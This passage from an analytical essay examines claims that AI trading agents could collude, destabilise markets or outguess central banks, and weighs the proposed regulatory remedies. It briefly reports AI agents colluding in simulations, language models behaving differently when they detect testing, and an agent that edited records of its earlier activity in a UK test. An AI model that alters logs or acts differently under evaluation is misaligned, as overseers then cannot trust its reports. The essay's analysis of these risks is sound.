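Brunnermeier concludes from *Ex Machina* that the design of AI traders is itself a source of financial instability. The results support this for the two designs tested, although the language-model tests used one model and three runs. The Q-learning programs' rush to withdraw was not collusion, since it made them worse off.

Brunnermeier cites Dou, Goldstein and Ji for his claim that collusion nobody can explain "enables undetectable pump-and-dump schemes". Their simulations show that an investigator looking for messages between the traders might find none. But the researchers could explain the collusion, and they detected it by changing one program's order and watching how the other responded. A regulator with copies of two firms' programs could run the same test. Collusion between more complicated systems may be harder to explain.

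The punishment strategy is also hard to reconcile with Brunnermeier's argument that AI will make prices unreadable. It worked only when a trader could reliably infer from the price what the other had done. If constantly changing AI strategies made prices hard for everyone to read, the traders could no longer tell when somebody had cheated. Collusion that arises through bad luck could survive, though better learning might remove it.

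Simple programs also need a very long time to learn. If a market ran one round a second for six and a half hours a day, 20 million rounds would take more than three years. At one round a millisecond, 20 million rounds would take less than a day, but 50 billion would still take over eight years. A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, but the program might then fail against rivals that behaved differently from the simulated ones.

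Goldstein thinks such experiments should carry over to real markets because the algorithms, unlike human volunteers, do not know they are in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning program, but some language models have behaved differently when there were signs that they were being tested. Even a program that behaves the same everywhere may earn different profits in a market with thousands of traders and changing rules. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, prices came closer to the asset's true value as the number of informed traders rose from two to nine.

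There is some evidence that language models collude, but it concerns the pricing of goods. Anand and colleagues cite experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents built on these models learned to collude in repeated competition. Language models may therefore not need millions of rounds of practice to collude, since they can draw on what people have written about pricing.

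### Evidence from real markets

Nobody appears to have shown that AI traders collude in a real financial market. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no evidence of it, and Goldstein explains that researchers would struggle to find any because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak reassurance that they don't collude.

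Research on shops and services has gone further. Dou (2025) lists petrol, rented housing and online shopping as markets in which firms use pricing algorithms. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted such software. That suggests weaker competition, though the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software. In a more familiar kind of case, the US government sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, in 2024, accusing it of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing.

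Researchers have uncovered collusion among human traders from prices alone. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began to use odd eighths and the gaps narrowed. The Justice Department later obtained recordings of dealers pressing one another to keep gaps wide. Colluding algorithms might not leave such recordings, but investigators could still examine their prices.

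Regulators can also use trading records to look for manipulation. In July 2025 India's market regulator temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the market. It alleged that the firm had pushed up bank shares in the morning and sold them later in the day, while holding much larger bets that prices would fall. Jane Street denied manipulating the market. The case shows that an investigation can begin with a pattern of trades instead of a message, although it did not involve AI traders inventing their own strategy.

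### Rogue traders

A single AI trader could also break its owner's rules. Brunnermeier compares this to three human rogue traders who deceived their employers. Nick Leeson lost £827 million and brought down Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Jérôme Kerviel cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, and Kweku Adoboli cost UBS $2.3 billion in 2011. Brunnermeier thinks an AI trader would escape detection more easily because nobody could explain its decisions and its designers could not put everything they cared about into its objective.

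However, Barings failed because of weak controls, not because Leeson's reasoning was too difficult to follow. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded it, so he could hide his losses in a secret account. His superiors in London also kept sending the cash he requested to cover them. Whether the trader is a person or a program, a bank can guard against this by having someone else keep the records and by checking every large payment.

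An AI program with access to a bank's systems might also alter the records, much as the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity in the UK test. If a bank runs 500 copies of one agent, all 500 could become rogue traders at once. Both dangers are reasons to limit what each agent can access and how much all of them together can lose.

### When every model sells at once

Rajan's worry about AI systems that all behave alike does not depend on collusion. In 1987 the funds with portfolio insurance sold together because they followed similar rules. If 10 funds each respond to a fall by selling $100 million of shares, the market has to absorb $1 billion. That rises to $9 billion if 90 funds use the same AI system and all respond this way.

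But Rajan doubted that AI systems would be so similar, because the three chatbots had rewritten "Mary Had a Little Lamb" so differently. In all three versions, though, a pale lamb follows Mary everywhere. Trading agents could likewise give different reasons and all sell the same bond. A better test would be to give them the same bad news and compare their orders.

Rajan also cites *Ex Machina* for the view that differences in design and training weaken coordination. Anand and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never put Q-learning programs and language models in the same fund, and the language models that disagreed were copies of one model. Their result does show that using the same model need not make everyone act alike. The Q-learning programs are better evidence for Rajan's fear of another 1987 crash, because they learned the same excessive caution and withdrew from a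 sound fund together.

### Making firms answer for the outcome

Collusion cases have traditionally depended on evidence of communication or intent. Goldstein thinks this may have to change for algorithms, which can collude without either. Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the outcome and requiring them to prove their innocence.

Courts have been able to establish intent when a person designed the strategy. In 2015 a US jury convicted Michael Coscia of trying to move prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". If a program had discovered the same strategy by trial and error, prosecutors would have had no such request to use as evidence of intent.

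Liability for outcomes would give firms a reason to test their programs before using them. But a regulator would have to know what profits or prices would have been under competition, and profits 10 per cent above the competitive level would be easy to miss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trading firms collude, and a statistical test catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. About 50 of the 59 suspects would be innocent, and those firms would find it very hard to prove their innocence if nobody could explain their programs' decisions.

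A more limited rule could require firms to keep a working copy of every version of their trading programs. When prices looked suspicious, the regulator could run the suspected firms' programs together, make one trade more aggressively and see whether the others retaliated. This would detect collusion sustained by punishment but not collusion through bad luck, where no program retaliates. Penalizing a firm for the second kind would also be odd, since its program had merely failed to buy enough.

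Rajan asked whom to hold responsible. The obvious answer is the firm that used the program and kept the profits. A supplier that sold similar programs to competing firms might share the blame. Dou and colleagues compare that arrangement to a cartel organised through a common supplier.

### Making cheating harder to see

Brunnermeier also wants to change how markets work so that traders cannot quickly see who has stopped colluding and punish them. He proposes frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all at one price. He also proposes matching the orders at random times and publishing less detailed information about trading.

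The simulations give little reason to expect batch auctions alone to reduce collusion much. In the market of Dou and colleagues, traders already placed their orders together and got the same price, much as in a batch auction, yet the programs learned to collude. They did not have to identify who had cheated, because a large price move was enough to trigger the punishment. Delaying the punishment would help only if it made traders care much less about later profits. The programs colluded less in quiet markets when the researchers gave future profits less weight, but a delay of a few seconds would hardly change how much a hedge fund values next week's profits.

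Random matching times would make the price a less reliable sign of what other traders had done. That might weaken collusion through punishment, but too much randomness could encourage collusion through bad luck. In the simulations, the extra profits were lowest at a middle level of noise. A regulator would have to find that level for each market. Nobody seems to have tested random matching times on such programs.

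Hiding information has the best experimental support, because collusion disappeared when the programs could not use the previous price. But the researchers could delete that price from a program's memory, while a real trader knows what it has just paid. Hiding prices from the public would also hurt honest investors, who already struggle to learn from prices in Brunnermeier's scenario.

### Requiring different systems

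Brunnermeier's last remedy is to require a variety of trading systems, so that no single design makes collusion easy. In the simulations, programs still colluded when one gave new results up to 100 times as much weight as the other. Both used Q-learning, so this was a modest kind of diversity, but it shows that different settings are not enough to prevent collusion.

Greater variety would probably do more against a repeat of 1987, provided the systems reacted differently to the same event. Products from different companies might not do so, since their models often make the same mistakes. Regulators could instead run firms' systems through the same simulated crash and measure how much they would sell together. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators first collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) adds that a rule may affect these kinds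 differently, and gives the example of swing pricing, which makes investors who leave a fund bear more of the cost of their withdrawals.

Variety in behavior can also do harm. In the fund game with θ at 0.6, the Q-learning programs all stayed and each got 1.20, while some copies of DeepSeek withdrew, which made staying less profitable for the rest. A regulator who broke up all coordination would prevent some runs and collusion, but would also prevent the kind of coordination that kept the fund safe when the Q-learning programs all stayed.

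## Why AI traders could outguess central banks

Traders who learn to cooperate can take money from other investors. Brunnermeier thinks they could also take it from the public by manoeuvring a central bank into keeping interest rates low or rescuing them from their losses. He expects AI to help them because central banks, unlike traders, explain themselves in public.

### From the policy rate to spending

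The Fed directly controls only a very short-term interest rate, while firms and home buyers borrow for years. Brunnermeier describes how the Fed's policy reaches them through traders. The central bank follows a rule, such as the Taylor rule, that traders can use to predict how its rate will respond as the economy changes. They combine this with their own information to form expectations about future rates and decide what to hold. Their trading sets long-term interest rates and the extra return that investors demand for taking risks, which affect how much firms invest and households spend.

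Suppose the central bank's rate is 4 per cent and traders expect it to stay there, so a two-year loan also costs about 4 per cent. If the bank convinces them that its rate will be 5 per cent next year, they sell two-year bonds until these yield about 4.5 per cent, the average of the two years' rates. A firm that borrows $10 million for two years then pays an extra $50,000 a year, although the bank has not yet raised its rate. In 2005 Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared this to Diego Maradona's goal against England in 1986. Maradona ran almost straight past five defenders because they expected him to turn.

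### What each side learns from the other

Central banks also study bond prices to find out what traders know. But those prices partly reflect what the central bank has told the traders, a problem that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin described in 2005 and that Brunnermeier calls the hall of mirrors. A simple version is

m = wc + (1 − w)s

where c is the inflation rate the central bank forecasts, s is the rate that traders' own evidence suggests, w is the weight they give to the central bank's forecast, and m is the rate implied by bond prices. Suppose the forecast is 2 per cent and bond prices imply 3. If the central bank knows that w is 0.5, it can work out that the traders' own evidence points to 4 per cent. If w could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, that evidence could point to anything from 3.25 to 7 per cent.

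Brunnermeier thinks AI trading would leave the central bank "blinded", because nobody could tell how the agents arrive at their expectations. The New York Fed regularly surveys investors about the rates they expect, but a fund manager may not know how much weight her AI agent gives to the Fed's forecast.

Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam described a related problem in 2018. A central bank that wants to raise its rate by a full point may fear a sharp fall in bond prices, so it starts with a quarter of a point. Traders who know this habit expect more increases, and long-term rates jump anyway. This gives the central bank a reason to take even smaller steps, which leads traders to read more into each one. In their model, society would be better off if the central bank cared less about the bond market. If AI measured the habit more exactly, small steps would protect bond prices even less. That might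 be useful, because a central bank that gained nothing by moving slowly could make the full increase at once.

### When indebted banks stop a rate rise

So far, both sides benefit from being understood. They become opponents under financial dominance, when banks can make a threat that Brunnermeier sums up as "tighten and the system breaks". Suppose inflation is too high, and leaving interest rates alone would do 5 units of harm to the economy, by the central bank's measure. Raising them would do 3 units of harm if banks carry little debt, but 8 if they carry so much that a rise would cause a crisis. The central bank raises rates only if banks carry little debt, so banks can prevent a rise by borrowing more.

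The threat works only if the central bank knows about the debt. If it wrongly believed that banks had borrowed little, it would raise rates and cause the crisis the banks had hoped to prevent. This fits badly with Brunnermeier's claim that gaming would be hidden in responses nobody can explain. The banks would have to let the central bank see their debt, even if they hid their reasons for borrowing.

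A central bank that couldn't tell how fragile the banks were might still decide not to raise interest rates. Brunnermeier expects it to adopt a max-min strategy, choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 8 if it raises rates and 5 if it doesn't, so it doesn't raise them. It would make the same choice even if the banks carried little debt and raising rates would have led to a loss of only 3. In that case, traders would get low rates without having to set a trap.

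Events in 2023 suggest that central banks are harder to stop than this. Rising interest rates had cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's long-dated bonds, and the bank failed on 10 March. Twelve days later the Fed raised its rate by another quarter of a point. It could do so partly because it had offered to lend to banks against such bonds at face value, which made a further rise less dangerous. But three days before the failure, the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, had said the Fed was prepared to raise rates faster, so the banks' weakness may have made the rise smaller.

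### Rescues that traders might plan for

Central banks lend in a crisis to save banks that are sound but short of cash. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million and holds loans that will pay $100 million next year but would fetch only $70 million today. If the depositors all want their money now, the bank fails unless the central bank lends to it. If the loans will instead pay only $80 million, the bank is insolvent and a central bank loan merely passes some of the loss to the public. Officials with one weekend to decide may not be able to tell the two banks apart. Central banks also buy assets to keep important markets working, and they can be equally unsure whether prices have fallen too far.

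So any promise to stay out is hard to believe. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In 2023 the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including those far above the $250,000 insurance limit.

A trader who expects such a rescue can plan for it. Suppose a fund's owners put up $20 million, borrow the rest and buy bonds that will gain $50 million if the central bank steps in. If it doesn't, the owners lose their $20 million and the lenders bear any further loss. The bet makes money on average if the chance of a rescue is above 20/70, or about 29 per cent. An agent that could predict rescues reliably would know when to make the bet.

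Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could even bring about a central bank rescue. They might make insolvency look like a shortage of cash, or build up positions that seem harmless until a central bank has to step in. Like the experts watching AlphaGo's Move 37, officials would understand the strategy only later. He adds that firms can change their form faster than regulators can rewrite their categories, so a fund could move its risky business to a kind of company that the rules don't cover.

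He cites no case in which AI has done this. A rescue also doesn't help everyone who might try to bring one about. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their money, while its depositors got theirs back. For the plan to succeed, traders would have to be among the people the authorities protect, or hold the assets that the central bank buys.

### What AI is said to change

Traders and central banks could try to outguess each other without AI, but Brunnermeier argues that AI favors the traders in two ways. First, a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions are training data, so AI agents can learn how it will respond. They can also learn which trades attract supervisors' attention and which risks the authorities' models leave out. Second, the central bank can no longer predict the market, because it can't interpret how the agents respond.

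The part about speeches and past decisions is the easiest to test. Brunnermeier cites *FOMC In Silico* by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025), which simulated the July 2025 meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve Fed officials who vote on interest rates. The simulation arrived at a rate within the range the Fed had left in place.

One meeting is weak evidence, but Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) have since tested a newer version on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o plays each member, using a biography and the member's past policy views. The simulated members receive the economic data available at the time, discuss the economy and then the interest rate, and vote on the chair's proposal. Before each meeting, the researchers reset the simulation to the actual interest rate.

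The simulation's average error was 0.083 percentage points. It correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change at 198 of the 218 meetings, and got the direction right at 68 of the 74 where the Fed changed rates. A simple Taylor rule got the direction right at about 49 of those 74. Combining the members' initial opinions mechanically, without a discussion, worked about as well as the full simulation, so most of the accuracy came from those opinions.

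GPT-4o could also recall almost every past decision when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair think the simulation didn't rely on this recall, because its errors were hardly larger after the model's training data ended in October 2023. However, the simulation correctly predicted the decisions at only 18 of the 23 meetings since September 2023. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right for 17, because the Fed cut its rate at only six of them.

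Forecasts made in advance have done no better so far. On 10 April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut at the end of April and a rise in June, but the Fed left its rate unchanged both times. They later corrected the program, and their July forecast was within 0.05 points of the rate the Fed kept.

The simulated Fed governor Lisa Cook was among the members who favoured the lowest rates in April. In October the real Cook voted to raise rates when the Fed held them, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Economic conditions had changed by then, but a trader who relied on her reputation would have been wrong about her vote.

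Other attempts have had mixed results. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) describes a similar debate between language models, which reached an F1 score of 0.48 when tested on 60 meetings. F1 penalises both missed moves and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Fernández-Fuertes (2025), in *Monetary Policy Shocks*, had language models predict each decision from what the Fed published before the meeting. Comparing those predictions with the actual decisions gave a less noisy measure of the Fed's surprises than market prices do.

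### Predicting a rate and predicting a rescue

To profit from predicting the Fed, a trader has to predict it better than the market does. Kazinnik and Sinclair's main benchmarks are simple rules, which are much easier to beat than the market. On the day before a meeting, there may be no profit left to make. In a working paper reported by Fortune (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found that the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely was right for every Fed meeting from 2022 to June 2025.

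Markets are less certain further ahead. On 31 July 2026 the chance of a rate rise in September was 56 per cent (Torres, 2026, *Fed Hike at Sept. Meeting Going For $0.56*). By 18 August traders on Interactive Brokers' prediction market gave no change a 71 per cent chance (Torres, 2026, *Fed Pause Likelihoods At 71% For Sept., 62% For Oct*). The Fed then raised its rate in September (Rogers, 2026, *Fed issues hawkish pre-midterm October rate hold*). Anyone who had known this in August could have bought a bet against "no change" for about 29 cents and collected a dollar. This suggests that AI had not yet made the Fed's decisions obvious a month in advance, though one outcome doesn't prove that the odds were wrong.

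A trader planning on a rescue would have to make a different kind of prediction, about how officials behave in an emergency the trader has helped to cause. The simulated committee did worst at unusual meetings. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Fed cut its rate by one point at an emergency meeting, while the simulation cut it by about a third of a point. In September 2022, the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 points and the simulation by less than 0.25. The simulation got the direction right both times, which may be enough for some bets, but misjudging the size could ruin a trader with a lot of borrowed money.

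Kazinnik and Sinclair have also used the simulation to test conditions that have never occurred. When a president publicly demanded a cut of one point, the simulated committee lowered its rate by about a tenth of a point. Pressure on the chair alone had no effect, because the other members outvoted the chair. A trader could similarly test how the committee would respond to a failing fund. But nobody can yet check such results against real meetings, and understanding in Brunnermeier's sense requires them to be right.

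### Cash that moves faster

AI could also make banks more fragile without predicting anything. In the earlier example, a bank's withdrawals rose from $200 million to $2 billion once software moved deposits automatically. If a central bank rate rise drew cash out of banks that quickly, it would do more damage. That damage could grow from 3 towards 8 even if no bank had borrowed more or planned a trap.

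Hortaçsu and Yoo (2026), in *When Cash Wakes Up*, examine how slowly institutions move the cash they keep in money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt, and how AI might disrupt this inertia. Less inertia would help a central bank in one way, because banks and funds would have to pass a rate rise on to savers sooner. But it would be dangerous in a run. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day without any AI agents.

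### Whether a central bank's own AI restores the balance

Central banks could use AI too, as Rajan pointed out, and they have begun to do so and to study it. At the European Central Bank, Holm-Hadulla's *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026) examined the simulated committee, which Kazinnik and Sinclair also presented to the Bank of England. In 2025 Kihara reported for Reuters that more central banks were using AI in their operations, though few seemed ready to let it set interest rates.

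A central bank could simulate itself to find out what traders are likely to infer from a speech. It could also have AI agents search for ways to force a rescue before anyone tries them. But the central bank would have to find every way that works, because a fund needs only one.

Simulating the market would be much harder than simulating the Fed. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes how Kazinnik and Sinclair built their simulated Fed committee from speeches, voting records and biographies. Trading firms keep their systems secret and retrain them, so a central bank with equally good AI would have less to train it on. This is the best support for Brunnermeier's claim that traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank used AI. Much of that advantage therefore comes from secrecy, which the law can reduce.

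Supervisors already have confidential information that no trader can see, including banks' positions and internal risk reports. They can add up the debts of all banks, while a single bank may know only its own. This helps against financial dominance, where the total matters most. But supervisors see less of how AI is used at lightly regulated firms, where a trap is most likely to be built. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that data on AI use are scarce in general and even scarcer for these firms.

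Having the information may not be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time. AI might have found the problems sooner, but someone would still have had to make the bank fix them.

### Whether traders would act together

Brunnermeier often treats the market as one player, but the banks in the example compete with one another. Suppose there are four banks, and each one that borrows heavily adds 1.25 to the cost of a rate rise. One such bank brings the cost from 3 to 4.25, which is still below 5, so the central bank goes ahead. Two bring it to 5.5, which stops the rise. If a rise costs each bank 4 and heavy borrowing costs it 1, no bank wants to be the only heavy borrower, because it would bear both costs. A bank that expects exactly one other to borrow heavily would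 do the same, paying 1 to save 4. With a thousand funds, a single fund's debt would hardly ever decide the outcome, so each would rather leave the heavy borrowing to others.

Trading programs that learn to collude could overcome this problem, though experiments have shown such collusion only in small simulated markets. Banks may not need to collude if borrowing is profitable for as long as rates stay low. In Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole's 2012 model, banks take more risk when others do, because they expect the authorities to help if all the banks are in trouble together.

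Some attacks also reward each trader separately. In September 1992 the British government was trying to keep the pound from falling below about 2.78 German marks. Traders, most famously George Soros, thought that a country in recession would not put up with the high interest rates this required. Each could profit by selling pounds before the price fell, so they all sold without needing an agreement. On 16 September the government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent, announced a further rise to 15, and stopped defending the pound that evening. Even without AI, the traders had correctly judged how much economic pain the government would accept.

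### When a central bank wants to be predicted

A central bank may welcome it if AI makes interest-rate decisions easier to predict, because long-term rates can adjust before the bank acts only if traders know roughly what it will do. Kalshi's perfect record of predicting the Fed's decisions on the day before meetings is partly a result of the Fed's efforts to prepare traders. Once most traders can make the same prediction, prices reflect it and nobody earns much from it.

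Brunnermeier answers that predictability can make the system fragile. When traders are sure of the next decision, investments look safer, so they borrow more, and a surprise would do more harm. From June 2004 to June 2006 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point at 17 meetings in a row, and Wall Street's investment banks borrowed heavily during those years. Cheap mortgages and weak regulation also encouraged them, so it is hard to say how much the Fed's predictability contributed.

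Traders who know a central bank's next interest rate are therefore much less of a threat to it than traders who know how much damage it will tolerate before it gives in. The experiments with simulated committees mostly test whether AI can predict rate decisions. Soros and others already had some knowledge of that tolerance in 1992, and no study has yet measured whether AI would give traders more.

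## The proposals for central banks

Brunnermeier proposes four changes for central banks that face traders who understand them too well. The banks would use simpler rules, replace deliberate vagueness with real randomness, sometimes bypass financial markets, and help shape the objectives of AI models. On his slides he calls these changes "counter intuitive", and several would undo what central banks have worked towards for decades.

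### Simpler rules

Brunnermeier thinks a finely tuned rule gives a smarter opponent more to exploit. Suppose a regulator uses twenty facts about the borrower to set the capital that banks must hold against each loan. Banks then need a lot of capital for risky loans and little for safe ones, which is efficient. But an AI agent could search for risky loans that look safe on all twenty facts. A blunt rule would instead require $10 of capital for every $100 of loans, regardless of the borrower. The invented figures below show each rule's benefit to the economy.

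| Rule | Banks don't game it | Banks game it |
|---|---|---|
| Finely tuned | 10 | −8 |
| Blunt | 6 | 2 |

A regulator with a max-min strategy compares the worst outcomes, −8 and 2, and chooses the blunt rule. If she knew the probability of gaming, *p*, she could compare the averages instead:

finely tuned: 10(1 − p) − 8p = 10 − 18p

blunt: 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

The two rules do equally well on average when *p* is 4/14, or about 29 per cent. Below that, the tuned rule does better. With a 10 per cent chance of gaming, the tuned rule yields 8.2 on average and the blunt rule 5.6, so the max-min regulator gives up 2.6 to avoid the worst case. That makes sense if a loss of 8 would be ruinous or if, as Brunnermeier assumes, nobody can estimate *p*.

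Brunnermeier takes the idea partly from robust control, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted to economics. A policymaker starts with a benchmark model and chooses the policy with the least bad worst-case result across a set of similar models. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high. In the benchmark model, raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation by one point, but the central bank fears that the true effect may be only half a point. If it raises the rate by 2 points, inflation could remain a full point above target. If it raises the rate by about 2.7 points, inflation will miss the target by no more than about 0.7 points, whether the effect is strong or weak.

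In this example, preparing for the worst leads to a bigger rate rise rather than a simpler rule. The size of the rise depends on which models the central bank includes. If it fears an effect of only a tenth of a point, it should raise its rate by about 3.6 points. Brunnermeier accepts that nobody can apply the method directly without specifying the range of AI behaviour to guard against.

Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result on contracts gives Brunnermeier a better argument for simplicity. Suppose the owner of a fund knows one strategy her manager could use, which would earn $100 and require effort worth $25 to him. He may know others that she doesn't. If she pays him half of the earnings, the known strategy leaves him $25 after his effort. He will switch only to a strategy that leaves him at least as much, so his half of its earnings must be at least $25. Her half is the same size, so she also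 gets at least $25 on average, whatever other strategies he knows.

A bonus of $50 for earning at least $60 would be better for her if he used the known strategy, because she would keep $50. But if he knew an effortless way to earn exactly $60, he would use that instead, and she would keep $10. Carroll proved that, under his assumptions, no contract guarantees the owner more than the best contract that pays a fixed share.

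The fixed share works because the manager can gain only if the owner gains too. A blunt capital rule doesn't give banks and regulators a common interest in this way, so Carroll's proof does not apply to it. Brunnermeier cites the result as support for blunt rules in general, but it supports only simple rules that tie one party's gain to the other's.

Banks have gamed blunt rules before. The first international agreement on bank capital, reached in Basel in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8 per cent of any company loan, whether the borrower was an oil giant or a struggling restaurant. Banks responded by selling their safest loans and keeping riskier ones that paid more interest. Regulators wrote the finely tuned Basel II rules of 2004 partly to stop this. The figure of 2 for a blunt rule that banks game may therefore be too generous.

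The tuned rules did not do well either. At Jackson Hole in 2012, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England reported that, among about 100 large banks in the financial crisis, a simple ratio of capital to total assets had predicted failures better than ratios that weighted each asset by its risk. Regulators have since required banks to meet both kinds of ratio. If a bank with $100 billion of assets needs $2 billion of capital under the risk-weighted rule and $3 billion under the simple one, it must hold $3 billion. An AI agent trying to get round these rules would have to find assets that look safe but are not, and the simple ratio would still limit how many the bank could buy.

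Brunnermeier wants blunt rules to be strict as well, because exceptions would bring back discretion for traders to exploit. Strictness may be the hardest part to achieve. In April 2020, after the pandemic had disrupted the government bond market, the Fed let large banks exclude those bonds and their deposits at the Fed from the simple leverage ratio for a year. It had good reasons, but traders learned that the Fed may relax a strict rule in a crisis.

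Brunnermeier does not describe a blunt rule for interest rates, and such a rule could do a lot of economic damage. Milton Friedman proposed one, under which the central bank would increase the amount of money by the same percentage every year. From 1979 to 1982 the Fed tried a looser version, with targets for money growth. Its interest rate fell from above 17 per cent in April 1980 to 9 per cent in July, then rose to near 19 per cent in December. The link between money and spending later became so unreliable that central banks gave up such targets. Brunnermeier calls blunt instruments "a retreat" and admits that they "tax good and bad risk alike".

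### Randomness in place of vagueness

Brunnermeier's advice on communication calls for "less strategic ambiguity" in the paper's abstract and sees "a case for more opacity" in the main text. These positions are compatible because hiding a rule is different from deciding at random.

Central banks have traditionally practised constructive ambiguity about rescues, refusing to say whom they would save so that nobody could count on a rescue. But if a central bank had, without saying so, saved every bank with more than $200 billion of assets, an AI agent that studied past rescues would find the threshold. Brunnermeier writes that models already analyse the Fed chair's facial expressions for clues. The ambiguity would then work only on people without such tools, who would still see the decisions as arbitrary.

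Brunnermeier concludes that "genuine randomization within announced bounds" is the only ambiguity that would still work, because no amount of study can reveal the result of a random draw that has not yet taken place. The central bank would publish the odds, and even its own officials would not know the outcome in advance.

Suppose a trader gains 3 if the central bank rescues her and loses 1 if it does not. With a chance *p* of rescue, her average profit is

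3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

She loses money on average if *p* is below 25 per cent. If the central bank announced that *p* would always lie between 10 and 20 per cent, she would stay out, because even at 20 per cent she would lose 0.2 on average.

A bet is unprofitable on average if the chance of rescue is below L/(G + L), where G is the possible gain and L the possible loss, so the odds that deter one trader may not deter another. A trader who uses mostly borrowed money might gain 9 and lose only 1, and the chance would have to be below 10 per cent to deter her. To deter everyone, a central bank would have to make rescues so rare that the lottery would hardly differ from a flat refusal. Limits on borrowing would help, because they make traders bear more of their own losses.

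Banks that had done nothing wrong would face the same odds. With a 20 per cent chance of help, a sound bank that was short of cash would fail in four panics out of five. The central bank could not exempt such banks, because it often could not identify them in time.

The lottery also doesn't solve the credibility problem that made ambiguity attractive. A promise to obey a lottery is no more credible than a promise to stay out, because officials who draw a refusal still have to let the bank fail. If traders expect them to override half of all refusals, a 20 per cent chance of rescue becomes 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the trader's bet earns 1.4 on average.

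A central bank would probably struggle to defend refusing a loan at random. Governments do use lotteries for some decisions: the United States has long used one to allocate visas for skilled workers when too many people apply, and tax authorities choose some returns for audit at random. People tolerate this when there are not enough places for equally good applicants, or when bad luck does little harm. But a central bank can create the money it lends, so it could not plead scarcity, and its refusal could put thousands of people out of work. American courts can also overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". A law that set out the lottery in advance would make a refusal easier to defend in court, but it would hardly help to justify the decision to employees of the bank that was refused.

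Randomness would be easier to defend in decisions with lower stakes. Supervisors could choose at random which trading books to inspect each week. A central bank could always lend to a bank in trouble but pick the loan's interest rate at random from a published range, say 1 to 5 percentage points above normal. That way, traders could not be sure of profiting from a rescue, and no sound bank would fail because of a random draw.

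### Two press conferences

Brunnermeier also considers having the central bank hold two press conferences. One would give people a simple account that keeps their expectations steady, and the other would provide training data for machines. A statement that reassures people may give machines something to exploit, and he thinks holding two press conferences would only partly solve this problem.

It is hard to see how a central bank's statements for people and for machines could differ, since any fund or newspaper could have its AI system read both. If the bank told people that it would "do what is needed" and told machines that it would raise its rate to 6 per cent if inflation reached 4 per cent, the second statement would be in the headlines within minutes. If both statements contained the same information, the machine version would amount to a data file. That could still be useful, since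 a saver's cheap AI assistant could read the file as easily as a hedge fund's could.

### When it is safe to be predictable

Brunnermeier warns that predictability "arms the opponent", yet he recommends simple, strict rules, which are the easiest to predict. The conflict is smaller than it looks for capital rules, because a bank can't make much money from knowing that it will need $10 of capital for every $100 of loans next year. Central banks can safely be predictable about limits, but being predictable about help is dangerous because a bank can make money from knowing that it will be rescued.

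Interest rates don't fit either case. A simple rate rule would help savers and firms plan, but it would also let indebted banks work out exactly how much they could borrow on the expectation of low rates. Brunnermeier doesn't say whether the central bank should randomise its interest rate too. If it randomly added or subtracted a quarter of a percentage point, a firm with a $10 million variable-rate loan would pay up to $25,000 a year more or less for no economic reason.

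The Fed has become quieter in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. Kevin Warsh thinks markets depend too much on its guidance. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reports that Warsh sharply cut the Fed's post-meeting statement and removed its hints about future rates. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that such guidance had kept markets calmer and borrowing cheaper, and that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. On a $400,000 mortgage, that is about $1,000 a year. Warsh also plans to reduce the Fed's rate-setting meetings from eight in 2026 to six in 2028. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, thinks this could make individual rate changes larger and markets more volatile.

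By Brunnermeier's reasoning, the Fed would be choosing the wrong kind of opacity if it said less, because AI agents could still work out Warsh's reaction function from his decisions. Traders with the best AI would then gain an advantage over everyone who used to rely on the Fed's hints.

### Going around the market

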